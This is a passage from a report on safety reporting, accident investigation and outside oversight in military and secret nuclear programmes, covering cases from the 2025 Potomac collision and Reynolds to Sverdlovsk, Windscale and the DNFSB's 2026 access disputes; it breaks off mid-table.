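The Army requires reports of all Class A to C mishaps and of work-related Class D mishaps. It encourages but does not require reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a helicopter passes a hundred feet from an airliner and nothing is damaged, the Army's rules do not require the crew to report it, even though the Army may learn as much from it as from a crash.

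After a serious mishap, the services offer witnesses safety privilege, which bars commanders from using what a witness tells safety investigators as grounds for punishment and bars the service from releasing it. A pilot who skipped a checklist can admit it to the safety board, while a separate legal investigation has to establish the same fact without that testimony. Safety privilege works only if witnesses expect the protection to last. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reports that Congress has demanded summaries of recent safety investigations. Witnesses may become warier if such releases expose what individuals said.

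Safety privilege is much less useful for near misses, because investigators usually offer it when they already know that something has happened. The services need voluntary schemes to learn about near misses that investigators don't know about. The Navy has long used "Anymouse" forms, which let sailors report hazards anonymously. Since 2017 a Pentagon instruction has required every service to set up versions of three airline programmes: protected voluntary reports, routine analysis of flight recordings, and trained observers who ride in the cockpit.

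The Army's schemes offer less protection than NASA's. Its pilots can file an operational hazard report, but not anonymously, and these reports do not go into a central database. Since 2020 pilots have also been able to report near misses electronically, and can do so anonymously, but reporting does not give them immunity.

### How superiors respond to bad news

Superiors can use their rank to make reporting easier. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, any sailor on deck could halt flight operations. Superiors did not penalise sailors for being wrong, and often publicly congratulated those who were right. In a well-known case aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended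 the seaman at a ceremony on deck.

A captain who praises an admission of error in front of the whole crew can change their expectations faster than most civilian managers could. Dietterich mentions that the Navy later adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a flight deck favours such habits because the danger is immediate, other people are watching, and everyone nearby benefits from a halt. It is harder to admit to a skipped inspection or a gap in one's knowledge when nobody else has noticed it.

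Missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took monthly tests on launch procedures and codes. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and treated anything below 100% as a failure. In January 2014 investigators looking into drug use found that officers had been sending each other the answers. Within weeks the Air Force had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some of whom had known about the cheating and not reported it. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the cheaters could have passed honestly but wanted perfect scores. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the tests pass-or-fail.

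The demand for perfection had deprived commanders of the information the tests were supposed to provide. If everyone scores 100%, nobody can tell which procedures the crews find confusing.

Sailors have falsified records even in the Navy's reactor programme, which outside reviewers admire for its written dissents. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water chemistry, which affects corrosion, and had then filled in false results. It found no damage to the reactor, but removed the submarine's captain and punished several of the crew. A routine review of the records had exposed the problem, which suggests that nobody aboard felt able to report it or thought it worth reporting. Seven years later, however, colleagues offered exam answers to a sailor at a Navy reactor training site in South Carolina, who told superiors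 and exposed a cheating ring.

Some companies reward such reports to encourage them. Sutton, Wolfanger and colleagues interviewed managers at 21 large companies for the Pentagon and recommend the practice in *Lessons on Safety Culture from Private-Sector Safety Executives* (2024). They found many of the companies through a government scheme that recognises good safety programmes and had no baseline, so their interviews cannot show that rewards prevent accidents. Rewarding the number of reports would probably also attract trivial ones. The Carl Vinson's officers gave a more convincing signal that they wanted reports when they rewarded a particular admission that had disrupted their own operations.

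### The 2020 commission on military aviation

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety reviewed more than 6,000 mishap reports from 2013 to 2018 and met thousands of pilots and mechanics. It held town halls without commanders present and did not attribute comments to individuals. At one base, a junior Marine told the commissioners his unit was reusing disposable $5 aircraft filters because it had no money for new ones.

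Each service's safety centre usually investigates Class A and B mishaps, while local safety officials handle Class C. The commission found the local reports inconsistent and often incomplete. A specialist at one safety centre estimated that about seven in ten Class A reports identified at least one type of human error from the Pentagon's standard list, compared with three in ten Class C reports. Yet safety officials told the commission that Class C mishaps may be the best warning of worse ones. A few inches can make the difference between a damaged wingtip and a fatal crash. Captain John Boone, who ran the Navy's school of aviation safety, suggested that squadrons sometimes investigate a near miss as thoroughly as they would a crash, partly for practice.

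The commission also found that nobody was enforcing the Pentagon's instruction on voluntary reports and flight data. The department's senior safety council did not meet between fiscal year 2010 and July 2018. The commission recommended a Joint Safety Council to set common standards and analyse the services' data together, and Congress created one in December 2021.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2023 GAO found that the Army had no system for tracking what became of recommendations from its accident investigations. It also found that safety officers in Army National Guard helicopter units had too many other duties to analyse hazards properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Pentagon has now set up another body, which includes the Joint Safety Council, to look for common causes of mishaps across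 the services.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. The helicopter's pilot was on an annual check flight, wearing night vision goggles. The crew were following Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the river that passed close to the approach to runway 33, where the airliner was about to land. The helicopter was above the 200-foot limit for that part of the route.

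Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes around the airport for years.

| Record | Close calls or close passes near the airport | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |
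| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| NASA's reporting system | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Radar tracks | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | Mainly the FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

Some of the reports may describe the same event. Many of the radar passes were legal, because a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner was allowed to keep clear of it by eye, but 85 of them were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Radar data also showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 in the 13 months before the collision exceeded the height limit at least once. The FAA had the data to calculate this but did not do so until after the accident.

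The Army knew almost nothing about this. It did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, request FAA data or routinely use what the FAA published. None of the pilots the NTSB interviewed remembered filing a near-miss or hazard report. In the year before the accident, the brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the battalion involved. Three were about wildlife strikes, one was about covers left open on a parked aircraft and one was about an off-duty event.

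Fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports, since the investigators found that the unit's climate was generally not punitive and that its members felt comfortable raising concerns. Pilots usually mentioned a hazard to an officer after landing and left the paperwork to safety officers, one of whom spent about 80% of his working hours on occupational health. Some crews may also not have known there was anything to report, because a helicopter's crew may never hear that their aircraft set off an airliner's collision alarm. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off such alarms.

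The brigade could not detect when its own helicopters flew too high. A flight-data programme could have revealed the problem without relying on anyone to remember it or have the courage to report it. The Pentagon's instruction called for such a programme, but an Army official testified that the requirement was unfunded and that the Pentagon had declined to provide money for it.

The FAA received many reports but failed to act on them. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, a group that included the tower's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected the markings because it used "hotspots" on its charts only for ground movements. Its national monitoring did not single out the airport, because it combined helicopter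 encounters with those involving all other traffic. Software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision.

The FAA's internal culture was in some ways worse than the Army's. Some staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and a former quality specialist at the tower said managers discouraged reports because they made the place "look bad". In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) adds that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and that early and later counts conflicted.

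The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, along with its failure to review the route and act on recommendations. It also blamed the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the airliner, and the Army for not making pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Its eight recommendations to the Army include a flight-data programme for helicopters, a survey of why pilots do not file reports, and a flight safety staff separate from occupational health. The Army had ordered its units to adopt a full safety management system five months before the collision, but gave them until the end of 2030 to comply.

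### Signs that reporting has failed

An assessor can begin by comparing the numbers of minor and serious events. From 2013 to 2018, the Air Force recorded about 33 minor (Class C) mishaps for every serious (Class A) one, and the Army about five. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety attributes the difference partly to the higher cost of repairing Air Force aircraft. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that people are hiding mistakes. A sudden rise in minor reports may be a good sign if it follows a new promise of immunity.

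Radar tracks, machine logs and repair bills provide a stronger test of whether a lack of reports is plausible. For example, if Army helicopters had been involved in only 20 of the 85 closest passes near Washington, and their crews had a one-in-five chance of reporting each one, the chance of receiving no reports would have been about 1%. The 20 passes and the one-in-five chance are guesses to illustrate the method.

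The content of the reports matters as much as their number. Bird strikes and open covers are easy to report because they embarrass hardly anyone. An assessor should look for reports in which people describe their own errors, question an order or object to a schedule. The assessor should also check whether the people doing the work write the reports. If safety officers write nearly all of them, the system is probably recording only what people happen to mention to those officers. The assessor should also ask a few people who filed reports what happened next. Since 2025 the Army has required a unit's safety officer to respond to every near-miss report, so an assessor can check for those responses.

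Uniformly good results deserve suspicion too. Two months before the collision, an Army inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant, or "green". Test scores at Malmstrom were close to perfect. When results look this good, the assessor can meet junior staff without their commanders and ask what will cause the next mishap, as the 2020 commission did on flight lines across the country. If several people give the same answer and nobody has filed a report about it, the programme's managers are probably missing other hazards.

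## Investigating accidents and publishing the causes

After a fatal crash, investigators need witnesses to speak frankly, while bereaved families and other operators need to know the cause. Safety privilege is meant to encourage frank testimony. The US armed forces try to meet both needs by investigating serious aircraft accidents twice. Governments have also used secrecy to hide the causes of accidents for decades, sometimes from people who could have used the information to prevent harm.

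### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious crash, the US Air Force sets up a safety board to work out how to prevent another. The board can name a likely cause without proving it to a legal standard. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains that the board writes its report in two parts, a purely factual one and one containing confidential testimony and the board's deliberations. Safety privilege covers the second part, which the Air Force restricts to its own people.

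A separate accident board, managed by the service's lawyers, investigates for legal and public purposes. It receives the whole factual part of the safety report but not the privileged part, so it has to question the witnesses again. The public can read its report. *Safety Investigations and Reports* (U.S. Air Force, 2021) bars commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. A criminal investigation takes precedence over the safety board until investigators have ruled out a crime. According to a later supplement (U.S. Air Force, 2023), anyone in uniform who breaks the rules on privileged reports commits an offence under military law.

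For civilian crashes, the NTSB has one process for both purposes.

| | Military safety board | Military accident board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The service | The service | An independent agency |
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | Lawsuits, discipline, informing families and the public | Preventing another accident |
| Witness statements | Confidential if the board promises it | Not confidential | Not confidential |
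| What the public receives | At most the factual part | The report | The findings and most of the evidence |

The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), an instruction shared by the American services, describes how the NTSB treats witnesses. The agency can summon them, but they may bring a lawyer and it cannot force them to incriminate themselves. The relevant parts of their statements become public. The NTSB's members vote on the probable cause in an open meeting. Federal law keeps their report out of damages suits, and a similar law stops courts from using a military accident board's opinion on the cause as evidence. Both systems therefore partly separate prevention from blame, but the NTSB does this while making its reasoning public.

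American courts have accepted the military's argument for confidentiality. *The DoD Safety Privilege*, an article in the Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*, says judges recognised that witnesses would be less frank without it, whatever the harm in a particular case. In 1963 a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold private testimony and deliberations, but not the factual findings of mechanics who had examined the wreckage. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, because promising witnesses confidentiality does not make the physical evidence more reliable.

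The privilege can also limit what people inside the service learn from accidents. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) reports that aircrews have long received compulsory quarterly briefings on the privileged findings, but that the Air Force did not require them for maintenance staff until recently. Mechanics could therefore miss lessons about mistakes that only they could correct.

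### The crash behind *United States v. Reynolds*

The leading American case on state secrets arose from a plane crash that followed a neglected maintenance job. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off from Robins Field in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment for a project to guide aircraft without pilots. It broke up over the town of Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. Three of the dead were civilian engineers. The next day, the local paper reported that the bomber had been testing secret equipment.

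Rudenstine (2013), in *The Irony of a Faustian Bargain*, reconstructs the accident from Air Force records. B-29 engines were prone to fire, and in May 1947 the service had ordered exhaust changes, including heat shields, to reduce the danger. A maintenance record from that June shows that this aircraft's shields had not been installed. On the fatal flight, an engine lost pressure at about 18,500 feet and caught fire. The pilot accidentally shut down a second engine on the other wing. When the crew opened the bomb bay doors so that people could jump, the aircraft went into a spin that pinned most of them inside.

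The Air Force's first investigators did not ask the surviving crew what had caused the fire or whether the engines had heat shields. The inquiry might have ended there if two of the dead engineers had not worked for the electronics company RCA. In November, RCA's executive vice-president, Frank Folsom, wrote to the head of the Air Force to complain that the bomber had a poor maintenance record and that its crew had not flown together. He asked for the official report and warned that RCA's development work would slow down until he had a satisfactory answer.

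A second investigation followed. Its report, dated 3 January 1949, concluded that the aircraft was "not considered to have been safe for flight" because it lacked the required exhaust changes. The fire had started when part of the exhaust system failed, and nobody had properly briefed the passengers and crew on how to escape. The Air Force classified the report as secret. In its reply to Folsom, it mentioned neither the missing changes nor the finding that the aircraft was unsafe, and assured him that aircraft did not fly when their safety was in question, except in an extreme emergency.

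The Air Force needed Folsom's engineers, so he had more influence than most people who ask about an accident. Although he could make the Air Force investigate properly, he couldn't make it tell him the result.

### The widows' suit and the 1953 ruling

The widows of the three engineers sued the government in 1949 under a recent law that allowed claims for negligence. Their lawyers asked whether the Air Force had ordered changes to B-29 engines to reduce the risk of fire, and whether it had made them on this aircraft. The government answered "no". It also stated that the engine fire had been extinguished, although the second investigation had found that the fire had spread to the wing.

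The widows then asked for the accident report and the surviving crew members' statements. The government first cited an Air Force regulation that kept such reports inside the chain of command. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed that disclosure would reveal a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified.

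The judge told the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. It refused, so he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court agreed with him.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of a department must personally consider the material and make a formal claim to withhold it, and that a court must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. If the circumstances show such a danger, the judge should not insist on reading the documents, even in private. A court should examine the claim more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence, but no need is great enough to justify disclosing a genuine military secret.

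The justices doubted the widows' need for the report because the widows had turned down the chance to question the surviving crew. The crew could describe the fire, but the strongest evidence of negligence came from investigators who had examined the wreckage and the maintenance history. The justices also assumed that the electronic equipment had nothing to do with the crash, so the widows could prove its cause without involving secrets. That assumption should have made them more interested in the report, because the pages about the cause might then have contained nothing secret, and a judge could have checked.

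The widows settled for 75% of what the lower courts had awarded them, or $50,000 less, according to Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade newsletter.

### What the report contained

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, found the declassified report through an internet search. It described the flight as a research mission for an "electronics project" but did not explain how the equipment worked. Its main conclusions were about exhaust parts and a missing safety briefing.

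The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused without comment in June 2003. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record* quotes their claim that the Air Force's sworn statements "were false". The families then sued in a lower court for the money they had lost in the settlement, but that suit also failed.

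The Third Circuit explained why in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To reopen a judgment after so long, the families had to show that an officer of the court had committed deliberate fraud, aimed at the court, and had deceived it. The judges would not find fraud if the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as true. Much depended on the word "its" in Finletter's objection to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took this to mean the secret equipment. The judges thought it more naturally meant the aircraft, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. Finletter could therefore have been claiming secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss. The Supreme Court declined to hear a final appeal in 2006.

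The claim had some merit as it looked in 1950. The report named the squadron running the project and said the mission needed a bomber able to fly above 20,000 feet. The Soviet Union had copied the B-29 from American aircraft that landed on its territory, and the trial judge in the later case suggested that the report might have alerted the Soviets to a fault in their version. The appeal judges doubted that anyone could still tell which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

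Rudenstine finds this unconvincing. Newspapers had described the B-29's engine fires and the programme to modify the engines months before Finletter's claim, and the report did not explain how the heat shields were designed. Fisher also argues in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the government misled the courts. Rudenstine believes the Air Force was protecting its reputation, while the Justice Department wanted a test case for a broad right to withhold documents.

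The 2005 ruling establishes only that Finletter's and Harmon's statements did not meet a very demanding test for fraud. It does not settle whether the secrecy was necessary. The false answers to the widows' questions are harder to excuse than the secrecy claim, because an official who feared exposing a secret could have declined to answer. Even if the squadron's name and the altitude needed protection, a judge could have removed them and released the findings about the exhaust.

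### Mayak, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The widows had known that there was a crash, but the Soviet government hid the fact that this accident had happened. The tank's cooling had failed, so the waste heated up and dried out until its chemical salts exploded. Wind carried about a tenth of the radioactive material beyond the site, along a strip roughly 300 kilometres long.

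Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, generally without telling them the real reason. The closed city that housed the plant's workers did not appear on public maps. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky after the explosion to the northern lights.

The story reached the West in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in a magazine article. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed it as rubbish. Medvedev then went through Soviet ecology journals and found studies of radioactive strontium in lakes, plants and animals. The studies did not identify the source of the contamination, but it covered too large an area for a deliberate experiment. The species listed pointed to the Urals, and the dates in the papers helped him work out when the accident had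 happened.

The CIA had known of a serious accident there since about 1960, and released some of its files in the late 1970s after Freedom of Information Act requests. Soviet officials acknowledged the explosion and explained its cause in 1989.

Their silence also affected people who posed no threat to Soviet security. The United States stored waste from plutonium production in tanks at Hanford, in Washington State. In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring special precautions for Hanford tanks that might explode or leak. American engineers were still filling the Hanford tanks in the 1950s and would have had good reason to study a real tank explosion then, even though the chemistry was not identical.

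### Tracing the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. According to the National Security Archive, analysts who re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting to an accident could also have exposed a breach of international law.

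Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to investigate on site. Speaking in the United States in 1988, Soviet doctors gave a detailed account of the meat theory and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and others who heard the account thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. He took a team to the city in June 1992.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe working without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families, copied names and dates from gravestones, and used local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each victim had been before falling ill.

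This produced a list of 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived. The team knew where 66 of the patients had lived and worked. Most had lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine had neither lived nor worked there. Five of those nine had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the reservists went home each evening, so they had probably been exposed during the day that week.

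The researchers then mapped where all 66 patients had probably been during the day that week. The map placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three had worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

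The date came from the city airport's wind records, taken every three hours. On 2 April the wind blew along the line of cases, away from Compound 19, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of April it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. Contaminated meat could have caused a cluster of cases, but it is unlikely to have caused human and animal cases in a straight line that matched one day's wind.

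The team also calculated how a cloud of spores would have spread in that day's weather, and the predicted zone was similarly long and narrow. The amount released could have been from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. The range is so wide because experiments on monkeys have given different figures for how many spores it takes to kill.

The study did not establish what the laboratory was doing or why the spores escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and noticed the mistake soon afterwards. He did not work at Compound 19, so this is not an eyewitness account. He suggested that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown the other way. That is hard to reconcile with the number of deaths in the strip, because the strip included a neighbourhood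 with about 10,000 people per square kilometre.

If workers noticed the release at once, the lack of a warning probably led to avoidable deaths. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the spores escaped. The most common interval between exposure and illness was nine to ten days, and some victims fell ill more than a month later. With an immediate warning, doctors could have given antibiotics to many people before they had symptoms. Instead, health workers put up posters about uninspected meat, and they burned supplies of it at checkpoints. They also offered vaccination and gave antibiotics to patients' households, but they had to organise this without being told the source.

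Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, as Russia's president, he said the KGB had admitted that military work was to blame. The head of his disarmament committee soon cast doubt on this.

### Windscale and the Penney report

Britain investigated its worst nuclear accident quickly and frankly, then kept the full findings from the public. The accident happened at Windscale in north-west England, less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion. The reactor, a large air-cooled stack of graphite, made plutonium for British bombs. Radiation causes graphite to store energy, which operators released from time to time by carefully heating it. In October 1957 they heated it a second time because the first release seemed to be dying out. On 10 October they found fuel burning, and they put the fire out with water the next day. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture,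 and the authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, completed an inquiry before the end of the month. His committee concluded that the second heating was done too soon and too fast. It also found that the instruments were poorly placed to measure the hottest parts of the reactor and that operators lacked detailed written instructions.

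The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, admired the report's honesty but refused to publish it, and had copies withdrawn. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets again, and worried that such frank criticism would turn Congress against the idea. In November the government published its own shorter account, which blamed inadequate instruments and errors of judgement by the staff, and traced those errors to weaknesses in the organisation. Congress changed the law to allow such sharing the following summer. The government released Penney's full report only in January 1988, under a rule that opened many official papers after 30 years.

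The Atomic Energy Authority acted on the report even though it was withheld. The authority left the damaged reactor permanently shut down, closed the similar one beside it, and set up a new safety branch. The government commissioned further reviews of the organisation and published their main conclusions. A programme can therefore learn from an accident while hiding much from outsiders, provided the people who run it read the candid version and have the power to make changes.

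Outsiders, however, could not test the diagnosis. Penney's committee thought a uranium fuel element had probably caught fire first, but could not rule out that the fire had started in one of the cartridges that the reactor was irradiating to make material for hydrogen bombs. Independent scientists had to wait three decades to examine the evidence for either explanation. The government also said little about polonium, another weapons material that escaped in the fire. When researchers took proper account of the polonium in the 1980s, they raised their estimates of how many people the accident might eventually kill.

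Some operators resented the published phrase about errors of judgement, because readers could not see how little guidance the operators had received. Staff have less reason to be frank with the next inquiry if they expect a public summary to blame them while the evidence in their favour stays secret.

### How long the public waited

The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979, five days before the release at Sverdlovsk. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. The commission heard evidence in public and reported that October, criticising the plant's owner, its supplier and the federal regulator.

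| Accident | Public account of the cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Kemeny commission, October 1979 | 7 months |
| Windscale, October 1957 | Government summary, November 1957 | 1 month |
| | Penney's full report, January 1988 | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | Yeltsin's brief admission, May 1992 | 13 years |
| | Meselson and colleagues, November 1994 | 15 years |
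| Mayak, September 1957 | Soviet officials, 1989 | About 32 years |
| B-29 at Waycross, October 1948 | Declassified report, found in 2000 | About 51 years |

These accidents are notorious because governments hid them, so the delays are not typical of military programmes. The Air Force published its accident board's report on the 2023 Osprey crash off Japan after about eight months, roughly as long as the Kemeny commission took. But long delays still occur in democracies. The US Navy began releasing the records of its inquiry into the loss of the submarine Thresher only in 2020, after a retired officer sued.

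The table also shows that the length of the delay can depend on what counts as publishing the cause. Windscale's delay is the shortest if a summary counts and one of the longest if it doesn't. A summary may be enough for a neighbour who wants to know whether local milk is safe, but an engineer at another plant needs the measurements, the operating instructions and the explanations that investigators considered and rejected.

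Someone assessing a secret programme should ask to read the internal and public versions of an accident report side by side, and ask for the reason for each omission. Omissions that protect a design or a location may be justified. If the public version leaves out overdue maintenance, missing instructions or a manager's decision, the assessor should find out who approved the omission and whether that person was responsible for the work that failed. The assessor should also check whether the mechanics, local doctors and operators of similar equipment received the parts of the report they needed, and how soon.

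## Letting outsiders inspect secret work

If the public is not allowed to read an accident report in full, somebody from outside the programme can read it on their behalf. That person needs a security clearance from the government and access from the programme. The United States ran its nuclear weapons plants for about four decades without such an overseer. It then created one, but since early 2026 it has refused to provide much of the information the overseer has requested.

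### Rocky Flats

From 1952 the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into cores for American nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, owned the plant, hired a company to run it, wrote its safety rules and judged whether the company followed them. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* blames this lack of outside oversight for forty years of contamination and health problems at weapons plants across the country.

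In May 1969 a fire at Rocky Flats burned nearly 350 kilograms of plutonium in a building that held more than a ton, according to Matthews (2005) in *Nuclear Safety*. Little of the plutonium left the site. But Colorado scientists led by the chemist Edward Martell distrusted the official assurances, tested the soil around the plant and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission then acknowledged that most of the plutonium in the soil had come from drums of contaminated oil, which had leaked in an open field for years.

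The energy department maintained that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984. After that, environmental investigators could treat bad practice at a weapons plant as a possible crime. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the Rocky Flats weapons plant. They got in by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat. The operating company, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, partly because the department had tolerated the company's conduct. The grand jurors disagreed with that decision and wrote their own report, but a judge released only an edited version.

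A police raid is a poor way to oversee a plant. The agents needed evidence of a crime before they could enter, and many dangerous practices are legal. But they could take documents without the department's permission.

### What the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can do

Congress had created a permanent overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board), in September 1988, about eight months before the raid. The Board has five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

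Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets out the Board's powers. The Board may employ up to 130 people, hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and station inspectors at the plants. It can also impose binding reporting requirements on the secretary of energy, including for classified reports. The secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary, and may refuse information only to people who lack the right clearance or do not need the information for their duties. The secretary also grants the clearances, so the Board's staff need permission from the department they oversee to do their jobs.

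The Board acts mainly by making formal public recommendations, which the secretary must answer publicly but may reject. It cannot fine anyone, license a plant or shut one, and its review of a new building must not delay construction. The department itself penalises its contractors. In August 2026, for example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, cited the operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for safety violations. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026) concerns an accident a year earlier in which a worker lost a thumb.

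Some work is outside the Board's remit. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an energy department presentation (Sosson, 2026), lists naval propulsion and the transport of nuclear explosives among the exclusions. The Board also does not oversee the safety of weapon designs.

For many years, the Board could get a response from the department just by making its advice public. According to an old AllGov profile of the Board, the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. The department has since rejected a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board had worried that a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers.

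Much of the Board's practical value comes from its resident inspectors, who work at five sites and write short regular reports. DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026) records that removing ceiling tiles during renovation of a glass workshop had disabled the fire suppression system. Nobody declared the system out of service until two of the site's own staff happened to inspect the room. Outsiders also learn from these reports. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) drew on a Board report about a fire that June at Los Alamos, in one of the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. The inspectors had noted that most of these cabinets have no automatic fire suppression.

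### The 2018 dispute and the empty seats

In May 2018 the US Department of Energy issued an order that limited the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to contractors and gave department officials more control over what information the Board could see. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the Board's staff told a hearing that August that they had since had trouble getting information, including documents about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

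Congress sided with the Board. In December 2019 it amended the law to specify that the Board's mission covers workers as well as the public, and that its access does not depend on how hazardous the department rates a building. The department revised its order, and in 2022 the two bodies signed an access agreement that Congress had told them to write.

The same 2019 law requires most members to leave when their terms end, even if nobody has replaced them. The Board needs three members for a quorum. It lacked one from October 2023 until 2024, and lost it again in early 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman left in October 2025, when his second term ended. Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, has been the only member since. After a year without a quorum, the Board loses the power to issue formal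 recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State. A president can therefore disable most of the Board by nominating nobody, without changing the law.

### The refusals of 2026

Lee (2026) told Congress in January 2026 that the department had not formally refused the Board anything, but that many answers were late or missing. Because of one delay, the Board had already missed its chance to give advice. Its staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test plutonium without a nuclear explosion. While they waited, NNSA's leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire and escape requirements, although NNSA's own experts had concluded that the exemption was not technically justified.

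On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell and Gregory Sosson, told the department's site managers not to grant any request that might exceed the Board's authority until headquarters had reviewed it. In April Lee attached their memo to a letter of protest.

| Subject | The department's position | The Board's reply |
|---|---|---|
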